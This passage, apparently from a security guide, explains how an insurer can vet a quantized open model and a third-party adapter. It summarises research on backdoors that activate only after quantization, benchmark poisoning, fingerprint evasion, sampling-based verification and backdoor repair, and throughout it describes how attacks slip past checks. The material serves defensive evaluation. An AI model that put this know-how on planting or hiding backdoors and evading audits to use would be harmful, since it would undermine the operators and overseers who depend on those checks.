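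The publisher also has to supply the calibration file. Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same text, and none of its 186 entries matched the published version exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but using the recalculated file changed 141 of the model's 335 arrays.

A check that accepts nearly identical copies can miss tampering. In one model with 1.1 billion 4-bit weights, differences between build environments changed 0.22% of those weights even without tampering. A check that tolerated this much variation would also have let an attacker make up to about two million small, randomly placed changes. An attacker who chooses the changes carefully needs far less of that tolerance. By slightly adjusting the weights for a single token, Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical checks detected the change.

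They therefore recommend an exact match, which is easier if the conversion program always rounds in the same way. On their two test machines, the default builds produced identical files for only one of four formats. With a compiler setting that forces separate rounding, all four matched. The setting made the model 0.06% worse at predicting text, a difference too small to distinguish from no change. As of September 2026, llama.cpp still did not use this setting by default.

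With a model as small as Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, it is simpler for the insurer to download Alibaba's full-precision file, check the hash, quantize the model itself and record the settings. It then doesn't need to trust a stranger's copy. Re-derivation is more useful for judging a copy that is already in service.

### Faithful copies of malicious originals

An exact match shows only that the original was converted as claimed. If the original contains a backdoor, repeating a faithful conversion produces the same backdoored file. A match also doesn't rule out a model built to behave well at full precision and badly once quantized, because faithful conversion activates that attack. The original therefore needs its own checks of provenance, weights and behaviour, and the quantized copy needs behavioural tests too.

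Similarly, a hash can show which calibration file the converter used, but not whether an attacker chose its contents to influence the rounding. The chat template also needs a separate comparison. It is stored in the model file's metadata, which Liu and Tsai left out of their comparison because llama.cpp writes local file paths there.

### Checking a random sample

For a very large model, a verifier may want to re-derive only some randomly chosen blocks of weights. The arithmetic is the same as for a clean run of behavioural tests. If an attacker has altered a share q of the blocks, a 95% chance of finding at least one takes k random checks, where

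k = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q)

If the attacker has altered 0.1% of the blocks, q is 0.001 and k is 2,994.2, so the verifier needs 2,995 checks. This number hardly depends on the size of the file, so sampling looks very efficient.

A careful attacker, however, alters far fewer than 0.1% of the blocks, which would be 4,000 in a file of four million. If the attacker alters only ten, 2,995 checks have less than a 1% chance of finding one. For a 95% chance, the verifier would have to check about a million blocks, a quarter of the file. Since changing a single token's weights can change an answer, Liu and Tsai recommend re-deriving the whole file where possible.

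The verifier also has to choose the blocks after the publisher has finalised the file, or the publisher could alter only the blocks that nobody will check. The verifier needs authentic original weights for each block. An ordinary hash covers the whole original file, so the verifier would have to download all of it to authenticate any block, which removes much of the benefit of checking only some blocks.

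### Adapters that misbehave only after quantization

An adapter can be dangerous even if the base model is genuine and the conversion is faithful. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (November 2026), Li, Zhu and colleagues demonstrated adapters that pass an audit at full precision but misbehave once somebody quantizes the base model.

In the usual arrangement, the owner quantizes the base model and leaves the adapter as it is. Leaving out the scaling constant, the model then computes with

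Q(W) + BA instead of W + BA

where Q(W) is the quantized version of the weights W. The two differ by the rounding error Q(W) − W, and the malicious adapter responds to that error. The attacker changes neither the base model nor the quantization software, so hash checks on both will pass. The input doesn't have to contain a trigger phrase either. The attacker picks a class of inputs, such as requests about a banned drug, and the adapter misjudges them only when the base model is quantized.

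Li and colleagues built an adapter for each of three tasks and tested each adapter with five 4-bit quantization methods. The table shows the share of targeted inputs for which an adapter produced the attacker's chosen decision.

| Attacker's change | Malicious adapter, full precision | Malicious adapter, quantized base | Harmless adapter, quantized base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels unsafe content safe | 7.3% | 47.7–94.0% | 6.7–10.0% |
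| Labels negative financial news neutral | 1.3% | 94.3–100% | 0–4.3% |
| Calls the wrong software function | 0% | 88.0–97.6% | 0% |

The 7.3% in the first row is not a warning sign, because the harmless adapter for that task made the same mistake equally often at full precision. On inputs outside the targeted class, the malicious adapters mostly performed about as well as the harmless ones. Measures of the weights didn't distinguish them either. For example, the overall size of the weight changes was 14.85 for the malicious moderation adapter and 14.82 for the harmless one.

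The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's exact settings. Li and colleagues tested the attack on nine configurations they had not used in preparing it, and the success rates ranged from 25% to nearly 100%. The rates were between 40% and 78% with three 4-bit toolkits they had also left out, including GGUF, and 12–16% with an 8-bit method, which rounds less. Merging the adapter into the base before quantizing often weakened the attack, but the rates still ranged from 1.6% to 98.4%, so merging is not a dependable defence.

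They propose a paired audit. The tester runs the same labelled cases through the adapter twice, once with the full-precision base and once with the quantized base planned for service. The tester then groups the cases by correct answer and calculates the share of each group that the model got right at full precision but wrong after quantization. If any group's share exceeds a chosen limit, the adapter fails. Suppose the insurer tests 60 claims that the model should refuse. If the model refuses 57 at full precision and approves 30 of those 57 after quantization, the share is 30 out of 60, or 50%.

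The audit rejected the malicious adapters in 99–100% of trials and the harmless ones in 0–4%. These figures are weak evidence of how often other harmless adapters would fail the audit, because Li and colleagues tested only one malicious and one harmless adapter for each task and quantization method, with 100 different batches of cases. The trials mostly show that the choice of cases made little difference.

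The limits were also generous, at 12.5% for content moderation and 50% for the other two tasks, so an attack on a narrow class of inputs could stay below them. If the adapter approves fraudulent claims from only one repair garage, and two of the 60 test claims come from that garage, they make up only 3.3% of the test. The audit also doesn't count cases that the model already gets wrong at full precision, so an ordinary backdoor that works in both versions would pass. The insurer should therefore also check the quantized model's total error rate, and repeat the audit whenever it changes the quantization settings.

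If an adapter fails, the owner can try to repair it by fine-tuning it on the quantized base. Doing this with up to 256 trusted examples per task cut average attack success rates to between 0% and 5.9%. The repair applies only to that configuration.

### Fingerprinting a remote service

An insurer that rents access to a model can't hash the provider's files, but it can send questions that different models tend to answer differently and compare the replies with those of the approved model. The pattern of replies serves as the model's fingerprint.

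Su and colleagues tested such a method with 40 questions. It identified the right model in 76.7% of three-way tests, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The task was difficult partly because two models gave exactly the same answer to 37.5% of the questions, although one was about 4.5 times the size of the other. Checking for a drop in quality can also miss a substitution. When Su and colleagues replaced Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-7B, the score on their tests rose from 92.8% to 100%.

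Fingerprinting also checks only the model, which is one of the six parts that Su and colleagues altered. A provider could keep the approved model but change the system message, the tools, the reference documents or the code that edits replies, and the fingerprint could still match.

Fingerprints are weaker still against a provider that wants to avoid identification. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) evaded nine of ten published schemes at rates of 94–100% and the tenth at 65%. The insurer can use fingerprints to notice a careless or undisclosed change of model. A mismatch is a good reason to question the provider, but a match is only weak evidence that the deployed model is the one that was checked.

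### Proofs of inference

A proof of inference is evidence, produced along with an answer, that the provider ran the agreed model on the insurer's input. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-step method that checks the model's activations.

1. The provider runs the model and sends the answer with a commitment, a short code calculated from all the activations. The provider can't change the activations afterwards without the change showing.
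2. The client chooses which parts of the computation to check. It favours layers with the most influence on the output but includes some random choices, so that the provider can't predict which layers are safe to alter.
3. The provider reveals the values for those parts, with a proof that they match the commitment.
4. The client recalculates the chosen steps from the published weights and accepts the answer if the results agree within a small tolerance.

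The proof added 98.6 milliseconds (0.97%) to a 10.165-second run of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. The client needed 12 milliseconds and no graphics card. zkLLM, an older method that proves every operation, took 803 seconds to produce its proof.

The faster proof gives a weaker guarantee because the client checks only a sample. In tests by Baser and colleagues, it detected 96.02% of attacks on Llama 2, while zkLLM detected all of them. On three newer models, it detected between 94.9% and 96.3% of attacks. A provider that always substitutes a cheaper model would soon be caught, but one that falsifies a single answer might not be. The rates depend on the attacks tested, and a provider that alters less of the computation would be harder to catch.

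Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this weakness in a similar method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. Their client follows one random path through the model, from an output back to the input, and checks the calculation at each layer. In their tests, this reliably detected when the provider ran a different model. But if a provider alters one value in a layer of 4,096, a single path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of reaching it. By the sampling formula, a 95% chance would take about 12,300 paths. At 3.4 MB per proof, the proofs would total about 42 GB if the provider sends each one separately, which is about three times the size of the 7-billion-weight model they tested. The researchers leave protection against arbitrary cheating by a language model's host as an open problem.

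The scheme by Baser and colleagues requires the client to have the published weights, so the insurer couldn't use it to check a provider's secret model. The provider also has to agree to produce the proofs, which cover only the model's own computation, not the tools or documents around it. The provider could send hashes of those other parts, but a dishonest provider could send false ones. Some processors can sign a statement of which software they ran, which is better evidence but requires trust in the hardware. If the insurer needs more certainty, hosting an open model itself is more dependable.

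### Benchmarks as a lure for poisoned data

Confirming that the deployed model is the one that was tested does little good if the test results were misleading. Leaked test questions can make results misleading, and an attacker can also exploit developers' wish for higher benchmark scores.

Wu, Hong and colleagues call this attack BenchDoor (*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, 2026). The attacker offers data that plants a backdoor in a model but also raises its benchmark score, which gives the developer a reason to train on it. In one example, the model gets better at judging whether social media posts are positive or negative, but labels nearly every post about AI as negative.

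The tests covered two models, with 3 and 4 billion weights, on three tasks in five scenarios each. The benchmark score rose in all 30 combinations, by 2.3 to 53.2 percentage points. The backdoors worked on 82.33–100% of new inputs that contained the trigger, although the attacker poisoned only 2–10% of the data.

In the simplest scenario, the attacker releases a poisoned training set and leaves the benchmark alone. Scores rose by 2.3 to 37.3 points on unaltered test questions, so the improvement was real. This attack belongs to the source stage because only the training data are poisoned and the benchmark results are valid.

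The other scenarios corrupt the benchmark, so they belong to the verification stage. If an attacker publishes a benchmark with poisoned test questions and a developer trains on them, the developer gets both the backdoor and an inflated score. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the Qwen model's accuracy rose from 58.7% to 99.0%. An attacker who controls both the training set and the test set doesn't need the developer to train on test questions. Wu and colleagues put the same hidden cue in both sets, and the models learned to use it. Accuracy on MMLU and the social media task rose above 99%, even though the test sets contained no poisoned examples.

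Wu and colleagues had an AI model paraphrase the test questions before training and then deleted any that were still too similar to the originals, but the backdoors still worked at least 90.33% of the time. This was because the triggers were topics or answer formats, which paraphrasing preserves. When Wu and colleagues tried rare words as triggers, the paraphrasing removed every one.

Searching the data for unusual text did not help much either. One standard filter found 2.8% of the poisoned MMLU questions and none of the poisoned examples for the other two tasks, with a false positive rate of up to 5%. The poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text, so a filter for unusually predictable examples might do better.

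Wu and colleagues ran each combination only once, on fairly small models, and didn't test whether developers would adopt a dataset because of the higher scores. When they used the poisoned data for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the backdoor worked at most 30% of the time.

The insurer should put little weight on published scores and instead measure accuracy on its own past claims. If it has kept those claims private, no publisher could have used them for training.

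## Combining the checks into one admission decision

An organisation has to turn the results of many checks into a single decision about a system. Suppose the insurer wants to attach a public adapter to Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, quantize the base model to 4 bits and run the result as an agent in its branch offices. The agent will read each claim and call one of four functions: approve the claim, refuse it, ask for documents or send it to the fraud team. The adapter's page advertises this behaviour.

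### The promotion gate and its record

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, March 2026) proposes standardising admission decisions with a promotion gate, a checkpoint that every model, adapter, dataset or software package must pass before it enters an organisation's training or production systems.

The gate checks two sets of claims from the supplier. Training claims cover how the supplier made the file: the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and logs. Release claims cover what the buyer receives: the file's hash and format, any bundled code, the results of scans and tests, and the permissions the file needs, such as network access. The supplier signs the claims and ties them to the file's hash, so nobody can reuse them for a different file.

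The gate then verifies any signatures, refuses unsafe formats and scans the files. An organisation that already runs suspicious files in a sandbox can add those results. The gate allows, quarantines or blocks the model, and produces a record of each decision that other software can read. In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines it and records the missing claims, the scan findings and possible remedies, such as repackaging the model in a safe format. If a sandbox run then shows an unexpected network connection, the gate blocks the model.

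Tan and colleagues describe how they plan to evaluate the gate but report no results. They intend to replay a known attack on a PyTorch package, run the gate on a collection of malicious files from Hugging Face and test it on backdoored models. They define coverage as the share of attack steps at which at least one policy fires. This measure could mislead on its own, because a gate that quarantined everything would score 100%. They also plan to count false positives and the quarantine records that give a reviewer something to act on, and these counts will probably be more informative.

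Revised official guidelines also recommend quarantine measures and tests of AI data before full adoption, according to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026).

### One adapter through the four stages

The insurer's record for its adapter might look like this.

| Stage | Evidence obtained | Still unknown | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
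| Source | The base model's hash matches Alibaba's. The adapter is a safetensors file with no custom code, at a pinned version, but has no signature. | Who trained the adapter, and on what data | Allow the base model, quarantine the adapter |
| Weights | The rank and layers match the adapter's description. Its scan score falls within the range of 20 clean adapters that the insurer trained. | Whether it has a backdoor that leaves normal statistics | Keep in quarantine, run only on an isolated machine |
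| Behaviour | At full precision, with stand-in tools, it makes no harmful call in 3,000 runs across 600 conditions. | Triggers unlike those in the test, and behaviour after quantization | Keep in quarantine |
| Verification | The insurer quantizes the base model itself and repeats the tests. The adapter now approves 21 of 60 claims that belong with the fraud team. | Whether the publisher intended this | Block |

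The adapter first goes into quarantine because evidence is missing, not because anyone has found a fault. The next two stages find no problems, but they don't show who trained the adapter or how it behaves in its final form, so it stays in quarantine.

The decisive test is the paired audit proposed by Li and colleagues, which uses 60 claims for each of the four functions. At full precision, the adapter sends 58 of the 60 suspicious claims to the fraud team. With the quantized base, it sends only 37 of those 58 there and approves the other 21. Those 21 are 35% of the 60 suspicious claims, and the insurer had set a limit of 5% before the test. One of the insurer's own clean adapters loses only one claim in the same test, so quantization alone is unlikely to explain the change.

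Each wrong approval is a correctly formed function call. Li and colleagues point out that software that checks only the format would carry out such calls. The insurer doesn't need to determine whether the publisher acted deliberately, because the adapter is unfit for this use either way.

A confirmed harmful result should block the adapter whatever other checks it has passed. This adapter had already passed the weight scan and the full-precision test, so a scoring system that averaged the four stages might have admitted it.

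### What two passed checks are worth

How much two passes should reassure a buyer depends on whether the checks tend to miss the same adapters.

Suppose that one check catches 80% of malicious adapters and another catches 70%. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past both is

0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06

or 6%. If every adapter that gets past the better check also gets past the other, the share is 20%, and the second check has added nothing to detection.

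The second check also brings more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 5% of harmless adapters, and these errors are independent, the share that at least one check flags is

1 − 0.95² = 0.0975

or 9.75%. Now apply both checks to 1,000 adapters, 10 of them malicious. The table gives the expected numbers, with independent false alarms throughout.

| Result | Malicious, independent misses | Malicious, misses on the same cases | Harmless |
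|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks flag it | 5.6 | 7 | 2.5 |
| One check flags it | 3.8 | 1 | 94 |
| Neither flags it | 0.6 | 2 | 893.5 |

If the checks' errors are independent, about 106 adapters get at least one flag, and about 97 of them are harmless. Blocking them all would reject ten harmless adapters for every malicious one. When both checks flag an adapter, however, it is malicious in about 69% of cases. A sensible policy would be to block adapters with two flags and quarantine those with one. Reviewers would then examine about 98 adapters, about four of them malicious.

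Among the adapters with no flag, about one in 1,500 is malicious if the misses are independent, and about one in 450 if they overlap completely. Both rates are much lower than the original one in 100, but the buyer can't tell from the two detection rates which one applies.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this kind of overlap for checks on AI agents' actions. The test included 560 actions that should be blocked. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% of them, and an AI model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two AI judges, each with a 10.5% miss rate, together missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected under independence.

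Checks that work in different ways seem to make a better pair than two similar ones. Yang notes that the study did not establish that the checks were independent, and no attacker was adapting to them. The rules also missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a separate set that mostly concerned cloud systems, which were outside the area the rules were written for.

Making one check more accurate does not necessarily improve the combination. When Yang added rules for cloud systems, the rules' miss rate (counting referrals to a human as misses) fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the rules caught nothing new that three AI judges had let through. Before paying for a second check, the insurer should test it on known malicious adapters that the first one missed.

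How an insurer counts quarantined adapters matters just as much. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. An insurer that quarantines 98 adapters with nobody to review them will probably end up releasing them under pressure of work, so it shouldn't count them as caught.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers with similar training made similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the task. *SAGE* (2026) concludes more generally that adding checks cannot guarantee a joint miss rate below the share of cases in which all the checks fail for a common reason.

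The insurer's checks missed the same malicious adapters because they all ran at full precision. If one malicious adapter in ten activates only after quantization, no number of full-precision checks can bring the miss rate below 10%. Running one of the existing tests on the quantized copy instead would help more than adding a third scan of the original.

### Repairing a blocked adapter

The insurer's developers may prefer to repair the adapter rather than lose it. Fu and Gao tested how much of a backdoor such repairs remove in *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (November 2026). Most of their experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the same base model the insurer uses.

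They trained a rank-8 adapter on 1,000 harmless technical instructions and 50 poisoned ones. After a trigger, the model told the user to run a command that would download and start an attacker's program. The repair, called weight projection, takes three steps for each matrix that the adapter changes:

1. Run 12 ordinary prompts with and without a short added ending, and record how the adapter's output changes.
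2. Find the direction u in which the output changes most.
3. Remove that direction from B, the second of the adapter's two thin matrices.

In symbols, the last step is

B′ = B − u(uᵀB)

where u has length 1. The repaired adapter can no longer push the output along u.

Projection cut the attack success rate from 60.4% to 0% on 240 test prompts with various endings, and from 70.3% to 0% on 1,000 prompts built from new instructions. It took under five seconds on a laptop and didn't require the trigger, because polite endings such as "thank you" identified nearly the same direction. Fu and Gao explain that an adapter's output has few directions, so the adapter amplifies almost any change in the prompt along the strongest one. Projection failed on one model, Spark-X2.6-4B, where the backdoor was spread over all eight directions and the original trigger still worked every time.

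#### What the repair left behind

Fu and Gao then merged the repaired adapter into the base model, attached a new adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. After one epoch (one pass over the five examples), the attack success rate was back at 100%. The untouched base model, given the same training, was still at 0% after one epoch and reached 100% after two. So the repair had hidden the backdoor but left enough of it in the weights to make relearning faster. Six other published weight-editing methods also let the backdoor return after one epoch, with attack success rates of 91.7–100%.

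The extra epoch used poisoned examples, so this result does not mean that a repaired backdoor comes back during ordinary training. But somebody who can add such examples to the insurer's training data could plant a new backdoor with one more pass. The danger is most realistic if the insurer keeps training on incoming claims, because a fraudster could submit several claims with the same phrase and staff might approve them.

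Retraining on clean examples gave better protection. The table shows the attack success rate on 12 prompts after one, two and three epochs on the five poisoned examples.

| Starting point | One epoch | Two epochs | Three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter repaired by projection | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Base model without an adapter | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Retrained on 50 clean examples | 0% | 100% | 100% |
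| Retrained on 100 | 0% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Retrained on 500 | 0% | 41.7% | 100% |
| Retrained on 1,000 | 0% | 41.7% | 100% |
| Retrained on 5,000 | 0% | 33.3% | 100% |

With 12 prompts, 41.7% and 33.3% differ by a single prompt, so the gain beyond 500 examples may not be real. A larger test used 50 prompts and three random seeds. Adapters retrained on 100 clean examples gave 6.7% after one epoch of new poisoning and 76% after two, while those retrained on 1,000 gave 0% and 42%. None resisted a third epoch, so clean retraining delays new poisoning but doesn't prevent it.

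Fu and Gao also propose a stronger repair that removes six of the eight directions from both thin matrices and replaces them with parts of a harmless adapter. In the larger test, the backdoor worked on 1.3% of prompts after one epoch and 43.3% after two, a result about as good as retraining on 1,000 examples. For the best results, however, the repairer needs a harmless adapter for a similar task, and a buyer who has one might simply use it instead.

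#### Why one layer was not enough

The third defence tested was a filter that examines the model's output before anything acts on it. It stopped 144 of 145 active payloads (outputs that contained the malicious command) and raised no false alarms on clean replies. This is strong evidence, but only about one type of payload, because the filter looks for dangerous commands and can't judge persuasive prose. It would not flag the approval of a fraudulent claim, for example.

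Fu and Gao recommend several layers because each defence leaves a gap that another can partly cover. Projection is fast but leaves part of the backdoor in place. Clean retraining leaves less of the backdoor to reactivate, but it needs suitable data and overwrites the skills the buyer chose the adapter for. The filter can stop a command that survives both, but it doesn't change the weights.

They also advise screening an adapter before repairing it, because projection damages harmless adapters. The screening could combine behavioural tests with *LoRAScan*, the activation check by Obidov and colleagues. A harmless adapter's strongest direction may be the skill its author trained. One adapter that gave short replies averaged 56 characters per reply before projection and 119 after, most of the way back to the base model's 141.

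Fu and Gao's full sequence is screening, repair, output filtering and periodic reactivation audits. In these audits, the owner trains a copy of the model on a few poisoned examples to see how quickly the backdoor returns. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger would have to guess what those examples should contain. Fu and Gao measured the steps separately and give no miss rate for the whole sequence, so its combined strength is as uncertain as that of the two checks in the calculation.

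For the insurer, training its own adapter is still simpler than repairing the blocked one. Retraining on 1,000 examples took Fu and Gao about nine minutes. They also did not design their repair for adapters that misbehave only after quantization, as the blocked one did.

### Admitting the replacement and reviewing it again

The insurer's own adapter goes through the same four stages. This time the source record is nearly complete, because the insurer chose the training claims and ran the training itself. If the adapter passes the weight and behavioural checks, and no group of claims exceeds the 5% limit after quantization, the insurer can allow this exact combination of base model, adapter, 4-bit settings, template and tools. It still can't rule out an unknown trigger, whether from Alibaba's training data or from its own old claims, so it keeps the runtime limits on tools, network access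 and payments.

The evidence required should also depend on what the agent is allowed to do. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) ties admission to the authority that an organisation gives an outside file, and finds that raw open models often come with too little evidence for high-authority uses. The insurer could start by letting the agent recommend decisions to staff, and let it approve small claims only after its recommendations have matched staff decisions for some months.

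A routine change to an approved model can make it unsafe. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) built models that behaved well as released but turned malicious after a user quantized them, pruned them (removed some weights to save memory) or merged them with another model. The attack succeeded on at least 20% of test prompts in 137 of 156 settings, which covered four base models, three kinds of attack and 13 transformations.

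One altered Llama-3.1-8B complied with 6% of unsafe requests before it was merged with a harmless model and with 93–98% afterwards, depending on the merging method. Even a setting as minor as the choice of calibration text could greatly change the result. In a version that inserted a brand name into its answers, one 4-bit method activated the attack on 16% of prompts with one calibration text and on at least 82% with each of three others. Zhan and colleagues also report a preliminary experiment in which harmless fine-tuning activated the attack.

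The attack in *All-in-One* requires control of a full model's weights, so using a genuine copy of Alibaba's model protects the insurer from outsiders attempting that attack. But quantization can also strengthen an ordinary backdoor. In one of Fu and Gao's comparisons on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, endings related to the trigger worked 6.7% of the time at 16 bits and 34.2% at 4 bits. *AGENTQ* (2026) extends the study of quantization-activated attacks to agents that use tools.

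The insurer can write the conditions for a new review into the original record.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of the adapter | Every stage, treating it as a new file |
| New version of the base model | Every stage, with new clean adapters to set the weight thresholds |
| Merge with another adapter or model | Every stage for each parent, then the behavioural tests and paired audit on the merged result |
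| Quantization or pruning, or a change of method, bit width or calibration text | Behavioural tests and paired audit on the new copy, with re-derivation if somebody else converted it |
| Further fine-tuning | Checks on the new data, weight comparison, behavioural tests and paired audit |
| New tool, permission, template or system message | Behavioural tests with the change in place |
| New version of the serving software | Source checks on the software, then a shorter run of the behavioural tests |
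| Public warning about a component or trigger | The checks that the warning concerns, even if no file has changed |

Adding a tool does not change a model's weights, so the earlier weight scan remains valid. Merging models does change the weights, so the merged model needs its own scan even if its parent models passed theirs. The insurer can keep running the approved version during the new review, unless a warning about that version prompted the review.

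### Defences against the four stages

In the matrix below, "prevents" means the defence stops the attack from reaching the running system if the insurer applies it correctly. "Detects" means the defence can reveal the attack, though often not reliably, and somebody then has to act. "Limits" means the attack may still work, but does less harm or works less often. A dash means the defence has little or no direct effect on attacks at that stage.

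| Defence | Source | Weights | Behaviour | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed publisher and pinned version | Prevents lookalike publishers and unnoticed updates | Prevents an outsider's copy from replacing the original | – | – |
| Safetensors and no custom code | Prevents code in model files from running | – | – | – |
| Signature on the whole bundle | Detects changes to bundled files after signing | Detects changes to weights after signing | – | Detects a file that differs from the signed one |
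| Membership probe (error rates depend on the controls) | Detects training on a known suspect collection | – | – | Detects some memorised benchmarks |
| Comparison with a trusted original | Detects altered templates and settings | Detects edits to a supposed exact copy | – | – |
| Adapter scan | – | Detects some poisoned adapters | – | – |
| Behavioural tests in the final configuration | Detects some effects of poisoned data | Detects some harmful edits | Detects triggers close to those tested | Detects some differences from the audited copy |
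| Weight projection | – | Limits some adapter backdoors | Limits triggered behaviour until retraining | – |
| Clean retraining | Limits the effect of poisoned fine-tuning data | Limits what remains of an adapter backdoor | Limits later reactivation | – |
| Converting the model oneself | – | Prevents tampering by an outside converter | – | Prevents a false claim about a converted copy |
| Re-derivation | – | Detects changes made during conversion | – | Detects a copy that does not follow from its original |
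| Private tests | – | – | – | Detects inflated benchmark scores |
| Output filter or tool-call monitor | – | – | Detects harmful outputs of the kinds it recognises | – |
| Restricted tools, network access and payments | Limits what malicious code can reach | Limits the damage from a tampered model | Limits the damage from an unknown trigger | Limits the damage from a false pass |
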